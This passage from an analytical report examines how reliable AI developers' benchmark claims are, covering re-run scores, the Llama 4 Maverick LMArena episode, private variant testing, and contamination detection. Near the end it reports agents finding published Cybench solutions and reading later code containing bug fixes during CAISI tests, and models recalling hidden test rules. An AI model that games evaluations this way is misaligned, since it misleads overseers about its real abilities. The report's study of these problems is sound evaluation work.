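Some of the site's figures also disagree. The home page gives p = 0.29 for the comparison between American and Chinese developers, but *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. The number of models is 447 on one page and 449 on another, and the number of benchmarks is 291, 350 or "400+". The figures may just be from different dates, and neither p-value is significant, so the conclusion doesn't change. More strangely, the methods page describes an example pair with a gap of +0.2 points as typical of the average, which is 25 times as large. Some very large positive gaps skew the distribution, so a gap far below the mean may well be typical of the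 pairs.

The interval from 3.5 to 6.6 is probably also too narrow. Many of the 194 pairs must share a model or a benchmark, and a fault in one host or harness would affect every pair that used it. If the calculation treated the pairs as independent, it overstated the amount of evidence.

### How both averages can be right

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between +0.7 and +5.0, since the pooled GPQA-Diamond interval lies entirely below Donahue's. More likely, the two studies measured different things.

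Epoch examined a single benchmark on which prompts and harnesses make little difference to strong models' scores. Donahue averaged over 15 benchmarks, some of which give developers more freedom than others. His example pair with the +0.2 gap is a GPQA-Diamond score for the open model MiMo-V2-Flash, and it fits Epoch's results well. Epoch also compared large developers' reported scores for leading models with its own controlled runs, whereas Donahue used whatever pairs he could find.

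Differences in settings may not cancel out. Developers tune the settings to their own models, while an independent tester with hundreds of models to run uses one standard setup, sometimes through a faulty host. These differences widen the gap between self-reported and independent scores without anyone making a false statement. Donahue's +5.0 is therefore a fair estimate of how much lower a score will be on an independent site, but a poor estimate of how much developers exaggerate.

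A third set of comparisons supports this reading. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-tested seven open models that had learned mathematics by practising on problems with checkable answers, using one harness and averaging 32 runs. The 14 published scores were on average 2.2 points higher than the re-tested ones. They were 5.2 points higher on the seven scores for AIME 2024, the contest that all of these developers reported, and 0.8 points lower on the other seven. Tu and colleagues warn that some published figures used different averaging methods or settings, and they treat the gaps as evidence of how sensitive the scores are, which seems right.

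### Re-running the baseline

A claimed improvement is the difference between a starting score and a final score, so understating the first helps a developer as much as overstating the second. The best evidence on this comes from small research models. Many of them start from R1-Distill 1.5B, a small open model from DeepSeek, and add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

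Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested the starting model and its descendants under one setup, running each model ten times on AIME 2024. The starting model scored 28.7%. Tu and colleagues later re-tested three of the descendants independently.

| Model | Developer's score | Re-run by Hochlehnert and colleagues | Re-run by Tu and colleagues | Lead over the 28.7% baseline (Hochlehnert and colleagues) |
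|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 | +1.0 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 | +6.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 | +8.3 |

The two re-runs are within about 3 points of each other for every model, and all six scores are lower than the developers reported. Open-RS3's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but almost none of that improvement remained. DeepScaleR kept a little over half of the lead its published score implied. Of the three models, Hochlehnert and colleagues judged only DeepScaleR's improvement significant across the benchmarks.

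Gains from other kinds of training held up better. Reinforcement learning produced real gains when applied to Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The best of three models trained this way scored 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for the starting model, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored higher still, at 82.9%. Gains held up most clearly in models trained on worked solutions from larger models. OpenThinker, for example, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for its starting model.

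*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compares the baseline scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised scores for the same models before training. Most of the papers gave baselines that were much too low. In several, the model scored lower after training than its official or standardised score before training.

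One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. The paper's baseline was about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. Measured from the higher baseline, the gains shrink to about 6 points with random rewards and about 14 with correct ones.

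This arithmetic may be too harsh. It compares a trained model's score from one harness with an untrained model's score from a better one, which might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't re-run the trained models, so their evidence shows that the size of the gains is unknown, not that there were none. Their more general argument still holds. If a better prompt and the right settings can produce the same improvement, the training may only have taught the model to cope with the test format.

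*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that putting meaningless placeholder text before each question raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text also beat the prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues had used. The team says its findings about training hold across several prompts. Still, if filler text can raise the score by 19 points, this model has no single correct baseline, and a claimed gain means little unless both scores come from the same prompt.

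Most of this evidence concerns small models from research groups, tested on short mathematics contests, where scores are noisiest. Large developers' comparison tables could contain the same fault, since many of these developers copy their rivals' scores or don't say where the scores came from.

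## Checking the tested model and its leaderboard rank

A successful re-run shows that the released model can earn roughly the published score, but it doesn't prove that the developer's score came from that model. Leaderboard scores are the most doubtful, because developers often enter a model anonymously before its release and can keep changing it until then.

### Matching a score to the released files

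A checker should first compare the full names. Leaderboard names often include a date, a reasoning level, a harness or the word "preview", and any of these can mark a version that scores differently. The ranking site Arena, known as LMArena in 2025, records name changes in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In December 2025 it renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" to show which variant had earned the score, and in April 2026 it added "preview" to the name of Trinity Large. Arena also lists some copies of the image model Seedream 4 separately because an outside company hosts them.

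If the developer of an open-weight model publishes checksums for the weights it tested, anyone can check whether the downloadable weights are the same. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The system prompt and chat template must also match, since both can change the model's answers.

Checksums don't help when the leaderboard never had the model's files. Before a release, the developer usually runs the model on its own servers, and the leaderboard receives only the answers. An outsider who can still reach that service can compare its word choices with those of a local copy of the released weights. *DiFR* used this method to check hosting companies. If the service has gone, the remaining option is to enter the released model separately and see where it ranks, as LMArena did with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

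### Llama 4 Maverick

On LMArena, users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and a 20-point lead corresponds to about 53%.

Meta released two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

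The weights that people could download were for a different version from the one ranked on the leaderboard. The ranked model was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, and Meta described it in fine print as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Meta had disclosed the difference, but even close observers missed it. The independent researcher Simon Willison told The Verge that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print, and he called the score "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

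Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the battles, in which the model tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena promised to rank the public version and tighten its policies.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model dropped from second to fifth under "style control", LMArena's statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April. Either the two versions differed in more than style, or the adjustment missed much of what voters liked.

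A gap of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality, because neighbouring models often had nearly equal scores. But other evidence also suggests that the released Maverick was not the second-best model in the world. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 tracked models at the time of release, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had now released its open version. Neither point explains why Meta advertised an open model with the score of an unreleased one.

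The Verge judged that Meta hadn't explicitly broken LMArena's rules, which seems generous to both companies. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, had already published a policy of listing only models that third parties could access as open weights, through an API or as a service. The experimental Maverick apparently wasn't available in any of these ways, so LMArena shouldn't have listed it.

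Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes a Financial Times interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to raise the scores. LeCun was leaving to launch a startup, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* recounts his other complaints about Meta's AI work. Still, his account is consistent with what Meta had disclosed about the LMArena entry, and it implies that some of the other published Llama 4 scores came from versions that nobody can download.

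### Other challenged scores

At least one of Meta's other scores held up. Epoch re-ran Maverick on GPQA-Diamond and got within 2.8 points of Meta's figure, so Meta didn't need a special version to reach about that score. The re-run can't settle a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions, because a model trained that way would do well in both Meta's test and Epoch's. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied the rumour and blamed uneven results on services that had not yet set up the models properly.

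Scout's first independent score was too low because the tester, Artificial Analysis, rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began accepting them, Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. Anyone who had used Scout's first score to accuse Meta of exaggerating would have been relying partly on this marking error.

Meta's headline claim for Scout, a context window of 10 million tokens (the amount of text the model can take in at once), fared worse. The site Fiction.live tested how well models understood long stories and found that, at 120,000 tokens, Scout answered 15.6% of questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. Scout may well accept 10 million tokens, but these results cast doubt on whether it can use them effectively. Fiction.live ran the test within days of the release, so some of the errors could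 have come from the faulty set-ups that Al-Dahle described.

Similar disputes arise over closed models. OpenAI objected to the score that ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, published for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI said the model beat Claude Opus 5 when run with OpenAI's latest API and two additional settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings "available to all API users". The Decoder took this as a concession that the original test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet's distinction would also work for open models if testers accepted only settings that any user of the weights can copy.

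### Private testing on LMArena

Meta tried many other versions before choosing its LMArena entry. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that work with images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. A developer could test all of its variants, see the scores and release only the best.

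Several of the researchers, including the first author, work at Cohere, which competes on LMArena. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's open model appeared in fewer battles than closed models. They disclose this, and their co-authors include researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other universities.

Battles also give developers data, because a developer that serves its own model receives every prompt that users send to it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, while Reka's models never exceeded 3.3%. Old prompts are useful preparation because users repeat them, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

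To see how much such data could help, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures. They tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult LMArena prompts with a language model as judge. The copy trained without LMArena data beat Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5% of comparisons, compared with 42.7% for the copy trained on 30% LMArena data and 49.9% for the one trained on 70%. The data improved the model's answers to LMArena's kind of prompt but not its general knowledge as measured by MMLU, where scores fell slightly, from 66.5% without the data to 64.4% with the 30% mixture and 65.9% with the 70% mixture.

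LMArena disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share | 29.7% of data for open-weight models, 8.9% for fully open-source ones | 40.9% for all open models |
| Gain from private testing | About 50 or 100 points in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes |
| Two identical models | Scores of 1069 and 1052 | Normal statistical noise |
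| Training on LMArena data | Win rate more than doubles on ArenaHard | ArenaHard is not the live leaderboard |
| Who could test privately | A few preferred developers | Any developer, if the site has capacity |

The first disagreement mostly disappears once the categories match, because Singh and colleagues counted open-weight and fully open-source models separately. Their two shares add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. On training data, LMArena is right that a gain on ArenaHard isn't a gain on the live leaderboard, although the two produce very similar rankings. On access, LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. But a public policy still favours large companies if small developers don't realise they can use it.

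### How much the best of many tests gains

The size of the gain is harder to settle. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It also argues that they mixed up two effects. A developer may pick a variant that is truly better, which LMArena considers a proper use of a benchmark, or one that scored well by luck, whose advantage fades as new votes arrive.

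Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice, which gives a rough measure of luck. The two scores were 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if the margins are 95% intervals. The best of 27 equally good variants would then score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena's estimate of 11 points assumes 3,000 votes, and would be about 19 points at 1,000 votes because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. So luck alone could plausibly add 10 to 20 points to a new model's score, which is far below 100 but enough to gain several places.

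Real differences between variants can raise the top score further. Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. Each version had done slightly better on different benchmarks, and Cohere had considered both good enough to release. A developer that enters dozens of versions and keeps the voters' favourite may end up with a model that really is better at winning votes. New votes won't remove that advantage or show whether the model is better at other tasks.

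LMArena defended itself by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The experimental Maverick is a clear exception. Willison also thought LMArena had skipped the most interesting point, that developers could test dozens of models and hide all but the best score.

### What the leaderboard changed

LMArena promised to mark some scores as "provisional" until a model had collected 2,000 new votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the broader but vaguer rule it adopted in September 2025, any model that a developer first tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score until it collects "enough" new votes.

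Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of 30 April, addresses the Maverick problem more directly. A developer that wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. The April text also let developers choose a system prompt, which could have changed a model's style without changing its weights. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apparently a later version, omits the sentence about system prompts.

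Arena still lets developers test several private variants and gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to ban the withdrawal of scores and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal.

LMArena did adopt a public list of retired models after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear than closed ones. Retirement can distort the ranking because LMArena infers how two models compare from their results against shared opponents, which works only if the conditions stay similar. But the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that is good at Russian would have had no chance to benefit from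 that increase.

### Why first place is fragile

The gain from picking a lucky winner doesn't require private testing. It affects every table in which the top score gets the attention. Suppose ten equally good models each have a true score of 75% on GPQA-Diamond, and each takes the test once. The standard error is 3.1 points, or 3.08 before rounding. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

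1.54 × 3.08 ≈ 4.7 percentage points.

The winner would therefore score nearly 80% on average and lead the runner-up by about 1.7 points, despite being no better than the other nine models. On a retest with new questions, its expected score would be 75%, and the developer might seem to have exaggerated. The winner's original score would exceed 75% by an average of 1.7 points with two models and 6.9 points with fifty. The same arithmetic applies to a developer that tests ten equally good versions of one model and publishes the best result.

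These figures assume independent errors, but models on a leaderboard usually answer the same questions. An unusually easy set raises all their scores together, which doesn't help any of them to win. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average excess becomes

4.7 × √(1 − ρ).

The excess is 3.3 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.5 points at 0.9. Shared questions therefore make the rank more reliable than the simple calculation suggests, although all the scores could still be too high or too low. A model can also get lucky if the questions happen to cover its best subjects, and only adding questions, not repeating runs, can reduce that luck.

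Real models differ in quality, so a model with a large lead probably deserves first place. The bias matters most when several models are close together. Arena now shows a "rank spread" for each model, giving the best and worst places that the margins of error allow. The evidence that a model belongs in first place is much weaker if its spread is 1 to 6 than if it is 1 to 1.

### What "state of the art" requires

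Even a precise average can hide uneven results across tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the leading models on ten public leaderboards, using up to 20 models from each. For each pair, he checked whether the model with the better average passed three tests. It had to win on more than 60% of the tasks, have an average lead greater than a fifth of the standard deviation of the differences between tasks, and keep its lead when any fifth of the tasks was removed.

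On the two leaderboards for language models, the better model failed at least one test in 39% of pairs in the MMLU results from Stanford's HELM suite and 44% of pairs on LiveBench. The rate reached 75% on one leaderboard for forecasting models. Across all ten leaderboards, the better model failed at least one test in about 891 of 1,702 comparisons, or 52%.

These rates cover all pairs among the top models, so they don't measure the chance that a particular first place is undeserved. But Oh found that failures on HELM were most common among the top ten, where developers are most likely to claim the state of the art. The first-place model on HELM led the second by only 0.08%.

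A model's average can be correct even if the model fails a test. A model can have the best average because it is excellent at a few tasks and ordinary at the rest, and some buyers will want such a model. Oh proposes describing this result as "ranks first on this benchmark" and publishing the share of tasks won alongside it. By this standard, Amazon's claim that Ergo leads the American open-weight models is stronger than most, because it covers each coding test separately rather than their average.

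*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) sets a higher standard, with five claims that each need new evidence:

1. The model's outputs earned the score.
2. The model beats named rivals under matched conditions.
3. The developer's new idea caused the improvement.
4. The improvement holds on independent tests.
5. The model is better at the real task.

A leaderboard normally supports at most the first two. In Maverick's case it supported them only for a model that the public couldn't download.

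The broad order of models is probably more reliable than first place. LLM Stats' *Benchmaxxed AI Models* compares developers' coding claims with other evidence for 49 open and closed models and finds a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. This is weak support, because the site combines many different benchmarks into each ranking and counts votes from its own leaderboard as "hard" evidence. Agreement also varies widely by benchmark. Developers' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a correlation of 0.69 with the other evidence across 23 models, but their scores on LiveCodeBench had almost no correlation with it across 11 models.

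## Checking whether the model had seen the test questions

A contaminated score can pass all the checks described so far. If a model learned a benchmark's answers in training, that knowledge is in its weights, so anyone who downloads them and runs the same questions will get about the same score. The model's rank may also hold up, but the score doesn't show how well the model would answer questions it hasn't seen.

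### How test material reaches a model

Test questions most easily reach a model through the web pages and public code it is trained on, which often include benchmark questions with their answers. Deleting exact copies helps, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that this can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions, answers copied from other models, and synthetic data (training text written by a model). A developer who asks a stronger model for practice problems may unknowingly get disguised test questions. TruthfulQA, an old public test of truthfulness, and fixed sets of safety prompts can leak in the same ways.

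A developer can also target a benchmark without using its questions, by training on similar ones or tuning the model to the answer format. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" only when the test questions enter the training data. Both can raise scores more than ability, but searching the training data for test questions won't detect benchmaxxing.

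How much a score is inflated depends on how often the model saw the test questions. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained dozens of models on data containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and larger models gained more from the same number. Further training on fresh data reduced the gain. A single copy in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a score is badly inflated.

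### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for passages that match the test. Outsiders can rarely do this for open-weight models because developers usually keep the data private, so they have to rely on the developer's own report, if there is one. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites an October 2024 analysis of 30 prominent models, only nine of which came with information about overlap between training and test data. Even an honest developer will miss paraphrased passages by searching only for matching words.

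### Asking the model to recite the test

A checker who can't see the training data can give the model the opening of a test question and see whether it writes the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models this way on MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any questions from a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after both models.

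Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. When Hochlehnert and colleagues gave it the full problems, under different settings, it scored 64.3%. The model could apparently get much of its score without the full text.

Some question endings are easy to guess, so the check needs a baseline. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama the first 80% of each question from AIME 2025, a contest held after both models were released. Qwen completed 16.7% of the questions exactly, and Llama completed 10.0%. On AIME 2024, which Qwen could have seen, the rates were 56.7% and 13.3%. Qwen's large increase over its AIME 2025 rate is better evidence that it had seen the older questions than its 56.7% completion rate alone.

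Wu and colleagues also argue that contamination explains why random rewards improved Qwen's MATH-500 score in the *Spurious Rewards* experiments. They generated new arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards reliably improved the model on them. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the new problems were long calculations rather than competition questions, and the team had to use a different reward formula. Qwen2.5 also did well on the newer contests and outperformed Llama on the generated problems, which shows that it has real mathematical ability.

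A stricter version of the check doesn't show the model any part of the question it might recite. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four open base models (models not yet trained to chat) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Some wrote out the next questions in the test, with the right answers. One recitation by a Baidu model reproduced the typo "examble" from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the text, the options and the reference answer all matched. They then recalculated each model's average score across 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for leaked questions.

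| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average without credit for leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Tencent Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Baidu ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems. Baidu's model falls from first to last of the four models, while the DeepSeek and Tencent models lose only 1.5 and 1.3 points, so contamination on this scale isn't universal. But the re-marking is harsh because it gives the Baidu model no credit for leaked problems it might have solved by itself, which cuts its GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. If the search found all the leaks, the model's fair average is between 68.55 and 85.17, so its true rank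 is unknown.

The search probably missed some leaked questions, because a strict rule fails to catch a leak when the model's text differs slightly from the benchmark's copy. Baidu's model reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with stricter tests. The rule can also raise false alarms. It flagged 13% to 14% of WinoGrande as leaked for all four models, but WinoGrande's questions come in near-identical pairs, so a model that sees one can write the other.

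Chat and reasoning models are harder to check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that after later training, the usual detection methods can perform close to chance even though the inflated score remains. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination and stages of training. A positive result can still be strong evidence of a leak, but a negative result is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

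### Recalling hidden tests

Agentic benchmarks can also leak through the hidden tests used to check the model's work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks.

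While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions, it stated at least one on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3. A judge model made these counts. A capable model could guess some of the rules, since vocal ranges for choirs are fairly standard, but the increase between versions is harder to explain by guessing.

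Moonshot's published score on this benchmark held up when Amazon re-ran the test, but neither company's result shows how many tasks the model passed with the help of remembered rules.

OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs come from public Python projects, and stopped reporting scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Many tests rejected correct solutions, for example by requiring a function name that the task description never mentioned.

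With flaws like these, a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that a good programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only", which its description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when the project had added it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini needed only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away in its questions, so OpenAI used a second model to check for that and reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model recalled or estimate corrected scores, so the size of the score inflation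 is unknown. All three models are closed, but open-weight developers draw on the same public code.

### Writing new questions and matching their difficulty

To find out how much a leak matters, a checker can write new questions and compare the scores, but a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 83.8% of 89 familiar coding tasks but 68.0% of modified versions, and that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Either overfitting to the old tasks or an increase in difficulty could explain both drops. The comparison could not separate the two because it had no control, meaning a person or model that could not have seen the original tasks.

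With a control, the calculation is simple:

inflation ≈ (old score − new score for the tested model) − (old score − new score for the control).

The hypothetical model Heron scored 91% on the published questions about medicines and 68% on the new ones. If pharmacists who have seen neither set score 88% on the old questions and 82% on the new ones, the new set is about 6 points harder, and 17 of Heron's 23 lost points need another explanation. This assumes that the added difficulty is the same for the model as for pharmacists, so a good design also matches the two sets on features known to make questions harder for models.

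Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, used this approach at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. They paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the number of steps in the solutions and, because models do worse with large numbers, the size of the answers. Then they checked the match in three ways:

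- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release in 2021, did about equally well on both sets.

The second check involved few people. The third is weak because both models are poor at arithmetic, so it could only have revealed a large difference. But together the checks make it unlikely that the new problems were much harder.

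The worst models scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that gets around 70% right, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3.6 points between sets of this size, so the 8-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop further (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), as one would expect if some had memorised it. Most of the variation in the drops remains unexplained, and some of it may come from training on similar problems.

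The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers of these models may have been more careful with the data, or that the models may have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral probably didn't clean the data for just one model. The reason hardly matters to someone relying on the score, because a score that holds on matched new questions still indicates how well the model solves such problems, even if the old questions leaked.

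A model whose score drops on new problems may still have learned more than the test answers. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Meta model over 25 times its size.

### Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

Testing a model on questions that appeared after its training data ends takes less work than writing matched questions. In the best-known example, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none out of ten recent ones, as Truong, Wang and colleagues recount in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*

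Few results are that clear, because questions change over time in difficulty and subject, and a recent date doesn't guarantee new content. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, then compared the evidence in these with the evidence the fact-checkers had used. Depending on the model, 17.1% to 29.3% of the claims counted as contaminated. One contaminated claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could reject it using his year of birth and the minimum age for senators.

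This definition of contamination is unusually broad. The models knew relevant facts rather than the test questions, and a user might consider that a strength. He et al. exclude claims that involve such facts because they want to measure how well a system finds evidence about new events.

They then let the models search the web and compared their verdicts on contaminated claims with those on the rest. Both groups of claims came from the same sources and the same three months, which removes differences between periods. The table shows macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to true, false and unproven claims however many there are of each. The last two columns cover the 154 claims that were clean for all six models.

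| Model | Macro-F1, contaminated | Macro-F1, the rest | Macro-F1, clean for all | Accuracy, clean for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 61.2 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 61.1 | 52.5 | 50.9 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 57.5 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 56.4 | 46.8 | 39.1 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

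By macro-F1, Gemini 3.0 Flash leads on the contaminated claims, GPT-5.2 leads on the rest, and DeepSeek-V3.2 leads on the claims that were clean for every model, though it was last on the contaminated ones. By plain accuracy, Gemini 3.0 Flash leads on both sets of cleaner claims. Only 19 of the 154 claims are true, so a few verdicts could change the macro-F1 order.

The drops were statistically significant for four of the six models, but not for GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2. The contaminated claims may also be easier to check for other reasons, such as having more written about them. He and colleagues confirmed that the two groups were similar in topic and style, but the groups could still have differed in difficulty. They cite two earlier fact-checking studies that used the cutoff date alone. One found no abrupt drop after it, and the other found a drop only for true claims.

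To compare dates, the tester also needs to know when the training data ends, which is a problem for open-weight models. He and colleagues list the cutoff as unknown for the DeepSeek and Qwen models.

### Looking up answers during the test

A model with tools may find the answer during the test even if the answer was not in its training data. CAISI calls this "solution contamination". In a November 2025 account of its own tests, CAISI describes agents finding published solutions to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the model must obtain a secret string. GPT-5 succeeded this way three times and o3 once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a later version of the code that already contained the bug fix.

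CAISI's agents had internet access so they could install software. Cutting off that access would have prevented these cases, but agents can also find answers in the test environment itself. Claude Opus 4 found later changes in a project's version history, though not the fix it needed, and CAISI once accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file.

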